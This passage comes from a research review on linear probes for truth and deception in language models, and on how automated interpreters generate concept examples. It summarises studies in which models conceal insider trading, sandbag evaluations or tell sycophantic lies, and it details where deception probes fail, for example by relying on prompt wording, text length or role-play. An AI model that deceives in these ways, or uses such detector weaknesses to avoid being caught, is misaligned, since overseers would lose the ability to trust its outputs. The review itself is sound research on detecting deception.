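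Transfer was surprisingly good in one test, which involved telling safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. At least 99% of the examples in the unlabelled training set were safe, and no method that used this set had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained only on labelled number comparisons reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 in the 8B model.

### One truth direction or several

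Transfer from comparing numbers to a task as different as recognising malicious commands supports the view that large models have a general truth direction that narrow examples often miss. The results with 41 datasets also support this view, because Liu and colleagues tested their probes on tasks that were absent from training. So does the finding that negations stop causing problems in the middle layers.

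Other results suggest that models have several truth directions, each covering only some kinds of statement. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes for Llama 3.3 70B transferred well among definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. The probes did no better when a prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. That result is weaker evidence, because the researchers labelled true statements as lies if they violated the user's expectations, which changes the meaning of the label.

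A single probe trained on all these kinds of examples did well on each of them. The researchers take this as proof that general directions exist, meaning ones that work across all the datasets. But the result does not show that the model represents truth in a single general way. If the model represents the truth of factual statements along u and the honesty of its answers to a user along a perpendicular direction v, a probe along u + v separates both kinds of examples, with somewhat more noise, even though the model represents the two separately. Testing on a kind of statement absent from training, as Liu and colleagues did, is stricter because the probe cannot include a separate direction for that kind.

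The study also gives direct evidence of narrow directions, which track only one kind of truth. The researchers fitted a probe to all the data, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this until they had removed the widely shared directions. After that, probes for a single kind of truth still worked on that kind but were close to chance on the others. A model can therefore have both general and narrow directions, and a probe trained on one kind of example may mix them.

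Steering experiments raise doubts about whether the model uses the general direction. The researchers measured how strongly Llama 3.1 8B preferred correct answers to wrong ones on factual questions, using the difference in log-probability. Pushing the activations along narrow directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, while pushing them along the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and a test with only factual questions favours directions fitted to facts. But the results are consistent with the researchers' suggestion that the general direction may be a sum of narrow ones. Such a sum could help detect falsehoods across many kinds of statements without being a single feature that the model uses.

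## Deception probes: which part of the example set matters most

Models can deceive without stating anything false, for instance by leaving out an awkward fact or failing a test on purpose. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to detect the intention to deceive. They built their example set from a pair of instructions, one honest and one dishonest, each placed before the same text.

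### Training a probe on two prompts

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes this method and tests variations of it. Building the probe takes four steps.

1. Take a short factual sentence, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris, France."
2. Place it after the prompt "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", and again after the same prompt with "dishonest" instead of "honest". The model doesn't write the sentence. The researchers insert it as the model's reply.
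3. Record the activations at one layer for every token of the reply except the last five.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which of the two prompts came before the sentence.

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) follows the same recipe with 306 pairs, each built on a true fact. Its "deceptive" training examples therefore contain no lies, and the label depends only on the prompt. According to Natarajan and colleagues, leaving out the last five tokens keeps the probe from using the truth of the sentence. Truth alone could not separate the two groups anyway, because they contain the same sentences. But a complete true sentence shows whether the reply obeys its prompt, which does differ between the groups.

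The original probe transferred surprisingly well for one trained on such simple sentences. Natarajan and colleagues report that its AUROC was above 0.96 on tests in which a model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on an evaluation (sandbagging). But it also raised false alarms, sometimes on completely honest responses. Follow-up work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive. Another study of probes based on similar instruction pairs concluded that they mainly distinguish recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. A probe that does this could still have a high AUROC on a test set without stories.

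### What 2,000 probes showed

To find out which training choices matter most, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Google's language model Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompt pair, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens that supply the activations. They then used an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in AUROC came from each choice. They repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

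| Source of variation | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Not explained by these choices | 23.6% | 18.4% |

The example set includes the prompts as well as the facts. On Gemma, the prompt pair and the facts together account for about 73% of the variation, so the examples matter far more than the layer or the choice of tokens. A reader could easily conclude that the examples hardly matter, because the paper calls only the facts the "training dataset".

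The small share for the facts is largely a result of the design. Suppose the activations for a sentence are the sum of a part F that depends on the fact, a part P that depends on the prompt, and a part I that depends on the combination. Every fact appears after both prompts, so F cancels in the difference of means:

Δμ = (P for "dishonest" − P for "honest") + average of (I for "dishonest" − I for "honest")

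Replacing facts about whales with facts about wars can change the direction only by changing I. Logistic regression does not follow this formula exactly, but it also cannot separate the groups using a feature that depends only on the facts.

The shares also depend on how different the tested variants are. If the AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.10 when the prompt pair changes and 0.02 when the facts change, the prompts account for 96% of the combined variance. If the researchers had compared only prompt pairs of similar quality, with a standard deviation of 0.02, each would account for half, even though the effect of changing the facts would be the same. The paper's 57 prompt pairs, almost all written by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, are very diverse and include seven control pairs about behaviour such as joking or protecting privacy. Including any of these control pairs in the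 comparison would increase the prompts' share.

The researchers tried only three layers of Gemma. Poulis and colleagues found that truth probes could reverse at one layer and transfer well at another, so a wider range of layers might have given a larger share. The scores in this analysis also come from only 150 responses from three of the ten test sets, so they would not show whether a choice of facts helps on the other seven.

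### A different probe for each kind of deception

Natarajan and colleagues then held the facts, layer and tokens constant and compared prompt pairs on all ten test sets, five of them from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models stay truthful when they have an incentive to lie. The default pair from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, selected on held-out responses from three test sets, raised the mean to 0.721. Choosing the best probe separately for each test set raised it to 0.797. The candidates for this last comparison used prompts from a taxonomy of deception that includes white lies, concealment and forgery.

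| Test set | Default pair | Best pair for this set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convincing a user of a false claim | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on a lie (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The 0.797 is an upper estimate, because the researchers picked the best probe for each test set after seeing the results on that set. If 16 equally good probes had independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.04, the best of them would look about 0.07 better than it was. The errors here are probably smaller on the larger sets and partly shared, since all the probes score the same responses. To check for this selection effect, Natarajan and colleagues selected a probe on one half of each test set and ranked the probes again on the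 other half. The selected probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% expected by chance, so some prompt pairs suit particular test sets.

The largest gain in AUROC, from 0.374 to 0.697 on known facts, came from a pair about giving a convenient answer instead of an accurate one. An AUROC of 0.374 means that the default probe tended to score the honest responses as more deceptive, so reversing its scores would give 0.626 without any new examples. Most of the improvement therefore comes from correcting the sign, which is useful in practice but is weak evidence that the new direction represents a special type of deception.

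To estimate an upper bound on performance, the researchers trained probes on 80% of each test set and tested them on the rest. These probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, so the activations for those nine contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive responses. Probes trained on the instruction pairs miss much of this information. However, the high scores may be partly due to confounds in each set, which a probe trained on part of the set can also use.

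Natarajan and colleagues also tested whether one can pick the right probe in advance. For each of 16 types of deception, they prompted a model to behave in that way or to avoid it, using different wording from the training prompts. The probe for the matching type beat the default probe in 12 of 16 cases and ranked in the top three in 8, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Knowing the type of deception therefore gives some help in choosing a probe. But many of the probes scored highly on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, which suggests that they share a more general signal. The model was also told to deceive, so the experiment can't show how a matched probe would work when a model deceives on its own.

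### Intent or traces of the prompt

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that instruction-pair probes detect the intent to deceive, which they think explains why the prompts matter so much and the facts so little. But the two training conditions differ only in the prompt, so the probe can use any difference the prompt makes to the activations. That difference might reflect an intention, but it might also reflect the word "dishonest", the role of a dishonest person, or the expectation that a false statement will follow. If the probe uses any of these instead, its performance will depend just as strongly on the prompts.

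One of the twelve training sets supports this simpler explanation. It contained no facts, and its activations came only from chat-formatting tokens. If the twelve sets appeared equally often among the probes, a share of 2.5% means that leaving out the facts changed the mean AUROC by at most about 0.6 of a standard deviation. A probe can apparently learn much of what instruction-pair probes learn without training on any true or false statements.

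Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found a similar limit in examples made with honest and deceptive system prompts, which set a model's behaviour for a whole conversation. In 29 to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model answered correctly despite the instruction to lie, so it may not have deceived at all. The probes detected both these failed lies and the successful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.998 in the two models he compared. Kumar thinks the probes probably recognise the type of prompt, although he allows that a model could have intended to lie and failed.

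von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, removed the prompt as a clue. They asked Llama 3.3 70B factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who rejects the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. In the second, the true and false answers both followed the character's prompt. A third test separated truth from obedience. For example, the model had to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe scored "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers as more honest.

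| Training examples | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts after "honest" and "dishonest" prompts | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Facts after "honest" and "untruthful" prompts | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Honest and deceptive replies in role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
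| True and false statements, plus answers that defy the prompt | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first row replicates the Goldowsky-Dill probe. Its score fell from 0.862 to 0.438, which shows that it had relied on differences between the prompts. The probe could still be detecting intent, because a conspiracy theorist who denies the moon landing may not be trying to deceive anyone. But a probe for intent should not have rated sincere characters as more deceptive than the assistant, as this one did in the test where it scored 0.862. Either way, the result resembles the known false alarms on role-play.

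The probe in the second row narrows the objection. It comes from the older method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues based theirs on, and it uses the same source of facts and almost the same prompts. Its AUROC was still 0.824 when the prompt could no longer help, so an instruction pair can produce a direction that also reflects the content of an answer. The two probes also differ in fitting method and layer, and either difference could explain why only one failed.

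In the obedience test, the Goldowsky-Dill probe tended to score the correct but disobedient answer as more deceptive. Its training examples may have encouraged this, since those labelled deceptive are true sentences inserted after a prompt that asks for dishonesty. In an example that fits this pattern, Natarajan and colleagues told a model to protect Boeing's reputation and asked whether the company had known about software problems before two crashes. The default probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on prompts about overt lies classified it as honest. However, the probe trained on replies to the same prompt also failed the obedience test, so the link between lying and disobedience isn't specific to instruction pairs. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models associate the two because developers train them to be honest.

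### Deception without an instruction

If the probes only recognised traces of an instruction, they should fail when a model deceives without one. The original results on insider trading are evidence that the probes detect more than such traces. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested this in a more controlled way on Llama 3.1 70B. One set of prompts instructed the model to be honest or to deceive. The other gave it a reason to deceive but no instruction, and a language model sorted the replies into honest and deceptive. All the prompts contained a scenario and the relevant truth.

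Luikham trained a probe on the instructed examples at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe separated honest from deceptive replies in the uninstructed set with an AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on those replies. Differences between the prompts are unlikely to explain this result, because a probe trained on the last token of the uninstructed prompts could barely predict whether the model would deceive (0.604). The instruction adds something to the activations at that token that is similar to what appears when the model deceives on its own.

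This is good evidence that the probe recognises more than the wording of the prompt. It doesn't establish that the probe detects intent, because deceptive replies also differ from honest ones in what they mention and invent. Luikham also chose this combination of tokens for its performance, and the study covers only one model. A probe trained on uninstructed replies transferred better, with an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed ones. Luikham suggests that deception without an instruction leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect those can detect the obvious ones more easily.

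Steering experiments support the same conclusion. When Luikham subtracted the instructed direction for omission, the average omission score of uninstructed replies fell from 49.7 to 17.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. For fabrication, subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of the deceptive replies honest, compared with 35% for random directions, although the number of replies was small. Adding the direction made the model fabricate much more often, but this is weaker evidence because adding it might have the same effect as an instruction to lie.

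### A shared signature in small models

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, claims that deception has a partly universal signature. His main measure isn't a direction. It takes the activations of all tokens in a text as a table, splits the table into perpendicular components, and calculates

residual rank = 1 − (sum of the eight largest singular values) / (sum of all singular values)

A singular value measures a component's strength, so the residual rank is high when eight components leave much of the table unexplained. In three small instruction-following models, lies told under a role-play prompt had a residual rank 1.4 to 2.6 times that of honest answers to the same questions. The lie had the higher value for every fact tested. Nyoma interprets this as a conflict between the model's knowledge and its output.

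To check that wrong answers alone don't cause the effect, he trained one version of GPT-2 to answer correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger word, and another to give the same wrong answers all the time. When the first model lied, its residual rank was 2.1 to 2.3 times that of the second. But only the first model's prompts contained the trigger, so the models differed in their input as well as in what they knew. Prompt length is another possible confound, since the role-play prompts are longer. In one model, padding the honest prompts to the same length reduced the ratio from 1.49 to 1.33 but did not remove the difference.

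Nyoma's linear probes are easier to compare with instruction-pair probes. A probe trained on lies about geography had an AUROC of 1 on lies about science and history. But all the lies used the same role-play prompt, and he warns that the probe may have learned the prompt. He added a second format, a bluffing game in which the model had to make a user believe something false. To compare models with different activations, he represented each activation by its cosine similarities to the activations from 48 neutral prompts. When both the format and the model family changed between training and testing, the mean AUROC was 0.821.

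This suggests that the probes detect more than one template. But they still learn from prompts that call for falsehoods, and their transfer between model families is fragile. For probes transferred from Qwen to Phi-3, padding the inputs to equal length lowered the AUROC from 0.96 to almost 0. Nyoma could not tell whether the original result had depended on length or Phi-3 reacts unusually to the padding.

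The study doesn't contradict the finding that different kinds of deception need different probes. Nyoma varied the topic, language, model and format, but the deceptive answers were nearly always false replies to simple factual questions. Natarajan and colleagues varied the kind of deception, including concealment and sandbagging. Lies about capital cities could have similar representations in many models even if none of those models represents sandbagging that way.

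### Finding a better direction in the same examples

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) tests whether changing the fitting procedure, while keeping the same examples, makes probes on Llama 3.1 8B transfer better. The examples were honest and deceptive replies in role-play scenarios. Yoo and Skapars split the activations into 100 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them. They then looked for a small group of components that would let a probe trained on role-play work on new tests. The table gives the AUROC for two of these tests.

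| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with labels from the test data | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test data, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The probes in the third row used only 8 to 15 components and still learned their weights only from role-play. The role-play examples therefore contain enough information to fit a much better probe than the ordinary procedure produces. Using the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe gave no improvement, which suggests that its strongest features were specific to the role-play scenarios. On a third test, also about insider trading, the ordinary probe already reached 0.874, so there was little room to improve.

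The third row is an upper limit, because choosing the components requires labelled examples of the deception one wants to detect. The second row shows a method that works without them. Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the training examples with the highest and lowest values on each component and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how well it would generalise. Using these ratings closed 78% of the gap to the upper limit on the insider trading report but only 25% on sandbagging. The study covers one model and one training set, so it is too early to say how often such ratings would help.

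### One concept or several

The results on transfer fit neither a single deception direction nor a completely separate one for each type. In Luikham's study, the instructed and uninstructed directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, where chance would give about 0.01. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared part s and a separate part, and the two separate parts are perpendicular to s and to each other and have equal length p. The cosine similarity is then

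‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + p²)

A value of 0.5 means that the shared and separate parts are equally long. Sampling noise would count toward the separate parts, so the true overlap could be larger. The shared part may also include features of the scenarios, which had the same structure in both sets.

Distinguishing between types of deception proved harder. Luikham trained a probe on instructed examples to tell fabrication, omission and honesty apart. The probe correctly classified only 16% of the uninstructed fabrications and 39% of the omissions, but 99.5% of the honest replies, so it evidently labelled most of the deceptive replies as honest. Its thresholds could be the problem, so the result doesn't prove that each type's direction differs between the two settings.

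The probes from Natarajan and colleagues also overlap. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave scores that correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. Those for concealment, bluffing and overt lies belonged to another group, and only the probe for counterfeit evidence belonged to none. The researchers conclude that their 16 types correspond to fewer directions. The grouping may partly reflect the prompts, since several prompts in the first group ask the model to embellish or invent something.

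The components that Yoo and Skapars selected for their three tests also overlapped little. The final selections contained 13, 7 and 14 components, and only five components appeared in more than one. The small overlap could reflect several concepts, or it could result from the procedure, which adds one component at a time and may choose different ones that work equally well.

Training can change how closely a model's representations of different kinds of deception align. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions trained to act as assistants. Probes for other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.62 in the assistant version. The part of the example set that matters most may therefore differ between two versions of the same model,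 even with the same examples.

Some of the apparent variety probably comes from confounds in the training examples. The probe in the last row of the table from von Klinski and colleagues was trained on statements about cities, translations and chemical elements, and on correct answers that defy an instruction to be wrong. It separated true from false answers for all 15 characters, with a mean AUROC of 0.976 under the same prompt, and stayed above 0.9 in two other models. Its perfect score on the obedience test is less impressive, because the training examples included the same kind of conflict. So one direction can detect many kinds of false answers once the examples separate truth from obedience. But all of the tests contained explicit falsehoods, so they don't show whether it would detect a model that conceals a fact or deliberately fails an evaluation.

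## How automated interpreters choose concept examples

Language models wrote much of the material in the deception studies, but people still decided which kinds of examples to contrast. An automated interpreter can make that decision too. The term covers any language model that investigates another network by proposing concepts, producing examples, running probes or explaining the results.

### From a question to a finding

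Suppose someone asks an interpreter whether a chat model represents sycophancy. Answering takes six steps, and each involves a choice that the person asking may never see.

| Step | Choice that can go unnoticed |
| --- | --- |
| A person or a model names the concept | Whether to look for "sycophancy", "politeness" or "giving in to pressure" |
| A language model defines it | Whether sycophancy means flattery or dropping a correct answer |
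| The generator writes or selects positives and negatives | How blatant the flattery is, and whether the negatives are neutral or blunt |
| A model labels the examples, or the prompt fixes the labels in advance | Whether a reply counts as sycophantic because it flatters or because the prompt asked for flattery |
| Software fits a probe | Which layer, tokens and fitting method to use |
| A language model reports the finding | Which of these details to leave out |

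An automated interpreter might report that "the model represents sycophancy", although the result holds for one definition and one pair of example sets. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey a related task, in which a language model describes what is common to the texts that activate part of a network. They report that these descriptions depend heavily on the prompt and the generator, and that language models often produce overly broad summaries. Calling a probe for compliments a probe for sycophancy would also be too broad.

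### What existing systems ask for

Persona vectors, a method Anthropic introduced in 2025, automate most of these steps. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the user supplies only a trait's name and a short description, such as "sycophancy: excessive agreeableness and flattery". A language model then writes pairs of system prompts, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it, and the vector comes from the difference between the two sets of responses.

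The short description affects what the vector captures. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a model tells a sycophantic lie when it abandons its answer to agree with a supposed expert. Such lies need not contain flattery, so a vector built from the short description might miss them. The negative examples also affect the vector, because a prompt that suppresses flattery may produce curt replies, and the vector would then run from curt to flattering. Later work on the "Big Five" personality traits extracts a separate vector for each end of each trait, ten in total, rather than assuming that one end is the reverse of the other.

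Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, use generated examples on a much larger scale, to compare methods for detecting concepts in Google's Gemma 2 models and for steering the models towards them. Language models even named the concepts. The 500 descriptions come from a public list of labels for features of sparse autoencoders, most of them written by two OpenAI models. Wu and colleagues note that such labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. They build each training set as follows:

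1. OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini decides whether the concept belongs to text, code or mathematics.
2. For the positives, gpt-4o-mini answers 72 instructions of that kind and works the concept into every answer. Its prompt discourages copying words from the concept's description. It also demands a link to the concept even if the answer is then not fully coherent.
3. For the negatives, the Gemma model under study answers 72 instructions of all three kinds, with no mention of the concept. Every concept shares these negatives.

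The paper does not describe any check that a positive example shows its concept. The filtering it describes applies to "hard negatives", which appear only in the test set. To make these, a chain of prompts is used to find words that are related to the concept but also have an unrelated meaning, and gpt-4o-mini then writes texts that use the unrelated meaning. For a concept about rivers, such a text could use "bank" to mean a business that lends money.

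MAIA, the best-known agent that designs its own experiments, studies single neurons in image networks. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) built it by giving GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, a set of tools for finding out what a neuron responds to. MAIA can retrieve the 15 photographs that activate the neuron most, write prompts for an image generator, edit images and measure the neuron's response to each image. Its conclusion therefore depends on which images it tests. The researchers found that it needs human supervision to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions from small samples.

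*AnyBottle* (2026) also uses a MAIA-style agent to label visual concepts. One version of its prompt, for models that can only process short inputs, instructs the agent to prefer small experiments with one to three image prompts or edits at a time, and the agent must conclude after 25 rounds. The tools in that prompt retrieve, generate, edit and measure, but none fits a probe. These agents choose inputs to test an existing neuron, whereas the examples chosen in AxBench and persona vectors define a new direction.

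### Prompt pairs written by Claude

Natarajan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the prompt pairs for their deception probes. They gave it the names of 16 types of deception from a taxonomy published in 1991 and asked for an honest and a dishonest prompt for each. Their request did not define the types, so Claude had to supply the meanings. For "backstab", the dishonest prompt is "Adjust your claims based on what the listener wants to hear." Most people would call that flattery or opportunism, and would use "backstabbing" for betraying someone who trusts you. A probe trained on this pair might work well, but its name would mislead anyone who saw only the results.

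Other pairs contain obvious confounds. The honest prompt for "bluff" tells the model to express its uncertainty, and the dishonest one tells it to sound certain, so the probe could learn to detect confidence. For "evasion", the honest prompt is "Answer directly and concisely", and the dishonest one is more than three times as long. In 13 of the 16 pairs, the dishonest prompt is longer than the honest one, with averages of about 11 and 8 words. Nobody has tested whether this difference affected the probes, but Nyoma's experiments with padding show that length can strongly influence a deception probe.

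Another 34 pairs vary the phrasing and do not target a type of deception. The instructions for these were stricter, calling for minimal differences, ideally just "honest" swapped for "dishonest". Some pairs come close, such as one that contrasts "a helpful and forthright AI" with "a helpful and misleading AI". So the generator can produce well-matched pairs when instructed to.

Claude also chose most of the factual statements that followed the prompts. The researchers asked it for 200 statements in each of ten categories that differ in logical structure, and let it choose the categories. The small effect they found for the set of facts therefore partly reflects the range of facts Claude produced.

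The paper does not describe any review or filtering of the prompt pairs. It prints the 16 pairs for types of deception, the 34 that vary the phrasing, and the requests that produced them, which allows readers to find these problems.

### Explicit, stereotyped and repetitive examples

A generator may make its examples too obvious. AxBench's prompt encourages this, because an answer that must mention a concept even at the cost of coherence will tend to mention it conspicuously. Nejadgholi and colleagues' study of explicit and implicit anti-Asian tweets shows how much this could matter, but it used real tweets, so it is still a conjecture that a language model asked for abusive comments would write mostly explicit ones.

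In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) chose not to have a language model label the features they found in an image generator. They argue that the labels could inherit the language model's biases and that the wording of the prompt could restrict them, but they did not test either concern. If the same biases affect the examples a language model writes, a stereotyped set for "nurse" might contain almost only women, and the CAV would partly represent gender.

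Low variety is especially risky in small samples. Tinaz and colleagues note that an earlier study used only a few dozen images to define each concept, and *AnyBottle*'s limits lead to similar numbers. Repetition is harmful when the examples share something besides the concept. If every sycophantic reply begins with "What a great question!", the probe can learn that phrase. AxBench reduces this risk by drawing the instructions for its positive examples at random from a pool of 1,000 for each kind of text, so the topics vary even if the generator repeats the same patterns.

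### Differences in style

In AxBench's training sets, positives and negatives differ in at least three ways besides the concept. GPT-4o-mini writes the positives and Gemma writes the negatives. GPT-4o-mini is prompted to write plain text without extra formatting, but Gemma is not. All the positives for a coding concept are responses to coding instructions, compared with about 15% of the negatives.

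Wu and colleagues included a baseline that counts the words in each text, ignores their order and never uses Gemma's activations. Its mean AUROC was 0.914, compared with 0.940 for linear probes and 0.942 for the difference of means. The researchers describe the baseline as exploiting statistical biases in text written by language models. Word counts can also succeed for a legitimate reason, because a text about the Golden Gate Bridge will probably contain the word "bridge". A probe could therefore do almost as well using nothing more abstract than vocabulary, but the result doesn't show that the probes rely on the generator's style.

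The hard negatives partly test whether the probes learned only gpt-4o-mini's style. The model writes these too, so a probe that recognised only its style could not tell them from the positives. If half of the test negatives were hard ones, such a probe would have an AUROC of 1 against the ordinary half and 0.5 against the hard half, or 0.75 overall. The probes did much better than that, so they must also have learned something more closely related to the concepts, though style may still be part of the direction they found.

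A direction that partly represents authorship or formatting should detect the positive examples well but add little of the concept when used for steering. The steering results are consistent with this. On a scale from 0 to 2, steering with the linear probe's direction scored 0.098, steering with the difference of means scored 0.239, and prompting the model scored 0.894. But steering can fail for other reasons, and Wu and colleagues do not attribute the low scores to style.

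### One model that writes, labels and judges

Gpt-4o-mini also judges the steering experiments, rating whether each output contains the concept, relates to the instruction and reads fluently. If it misinterprets a concept, it may write the wrong positive examples and later give high marks to outputs with the same error. Prompting, the method that scored best, also uses prompts written by gpt-4o-mini, so it may have benefited from prompts that match the judge's interpretation of each concept.

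These risks are conjectures, but the researchers did find that the judge could overlook a missing concept. When they asked for an overall rating in a single prompt, the rating usually did not reflect the concept's absence as long as the output followed the instruction, so they scored the three qualities separately. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which disputes AxBench's low ranking of sparse autoencoders in its title, still uses AxBench's concept ratings but also prints randomly chosen outputs so that readers can look for obvious flaws.

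High agreement between a generator and its reviewer can be misleading, because a reviewer who misses more errors agrees more often. Suppose, for illustration, that a generator misunderstands 10% of concepts, and a human reviewer rejects nine out of ten of the resulting example sets and accepts all the good ones. The reviewer then accepts 91% of all sets, and about 1% of the accepted sets are wrong. If the generator reviews its own work and also accepts all the good sets, but rejects only one in ten of the bad ones, it accepts 99% of all sets, and about 9% of those are wrong.

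Labelling can become circular even when different models choose the concepts and label the texts. In *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability*, Sun, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) build text classifiers with a layer in which each neuron is meant to stand for one named concept. They give ChatGPT the name of a class and four sample features written by people, and it lists other features that texts of that class often have. For positive and negative film reviews, this gave 208 concepts. A second model then scores how similar each review is to each concept, and the neurons learn to reproduce those scores.

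Before training, the researchers "correct" the scores by setting each concept's score to zero for every review outside the class for which ChatGPT listed it. Suppose ChatGPT listed "superb acting" for positive reviews, and a negative review and a positive review contain the same sentence praising the acting. Both might start with a score of 0.6, but the correction changes the negative review's score to 0. The neuron named "superb acting" is therefore trained partly to detect whether the review is positive.

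The correction raised accuracy on film reviews from 91.4% to 94.7%, slightly above the 94.2% of an ordinary classifier. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the correction repairs inaccurate scores. But the corrected scores contain the answer the classifier has to predict, so accuracy could rise even if the neurons became worse at recognising good acting. In a separate evaluation of faithfulness, the classifiers received 1.39 times the average rating of a random baseline. A neuron that responded only to positive reviews could probably also beat that baseline.

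Rott Shaham and colleagues faced the same problem when they evaluated MAIA. In one test, GPT-4 turned descriptions of a neuron into prompts for new images, and another instance decided which prompts fitted which description. This test uses the neuron's real responses, but only to images that GPT-4 considered relevant. The researchers therefore also built artificial neurons whose correct descriptions they knew, which provide better evidence because the correct answer does not come from the model under test. On these neurons, human judges preferred MAIA's description to an older automated method's in 73% of comparisons, and to a human expert's in 53%.

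### A hiring model with two answers

The examples an interpreter writes can alone determine its answer to a question. Suppose a company uses a network to score job applications and asks an interpreter whether the network is biased against women. The relevant layer has two activations. The first rises with signs that the applicant is a woman, such as her name. The second is 5 if the CV contains a career break and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the hiring score with respect to these activations is (0.2, −1) for every application, so signs that the applicant is a woman raise the score slightly, while a career break lowers it sharply.

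The interpreter could reasonably write two versions of each CV that differ only in whether the name is a woman's or a man's. A quarter of these CVs contain a career break. It could also reasonably write CVs that seem typical of women and of men, because real applicants differ in more than their names. In that set, 40% of the women's CVs and 10% of the men's contain a career break.

| Example set | Mean for women | Mean for men | CAV (not scaled) | Sensitivity | TCAV score |
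| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same CVs, different names | (3, 1.25) | (1, 1.25) | (2, 0) | +0.4 | 1 |
| Typical CVs | (3, 2) | (1, 0.5) | (2, 1.5) | −1.1 | 0 |

With the first set, the interpreter would report that the network slightly favours women, and with the second, that it is clearly biased against them. The two CAVs have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and both probes separate their examples almost perfectly. Adding more examples of either kind would only make each result more stable.

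Neither answer is a mistake. The first set tests whether the network reacts to gender itself, and the second tests whether it disadvantages CVs with features that are supposedly more common among women. Lawyers call these direct and indirect discrimination. The word "biased" covers both, so the interpreter chose between them when it wrote the examples. A one-sentence report would not show which one it chose.

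The second answer also depends on how much more common the interpreter makes career breaks in women's CVs than in men's. If the share of CVs with a break is higher among women by d, the sensitivity is 0.4 − 5d, which is negative when d exceeds 8 percentage points. The interpreter used a difference of 30 points. If the difference among real applicants were 5 points, the sensitivity would be +0.15 and the TCAV score would be 1, so the finding of bias would have come from a stereotype in the generator.

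### What automation makes easier

The same interpreter could resolve the contradiction by writing examples for all four combinations: a woman's or a man's name, with or without a career break. Comparing them would show a sensitivity of +0.4 to the name alone and −5 to a career break alone. The company could then look up how common breaks are among its applicants instead of relying on the generator's guess. Writing matched sets like these by hand is tedious, which may be why people seldom do it.

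Generating these examples with a language model costs almost nothing. Each example in AxBench cost less than $0.00006. At that price, 60 texts for each of the four combinations would cost about 1.5 cents, though CVs may be longer and so cost more. Wu and colleagues put the cost of a concept with 144 training examples at about $0.008, and released data for 16,000 concepts. At these prices, an analyst can afford to define a concept in several ways and compare the results.

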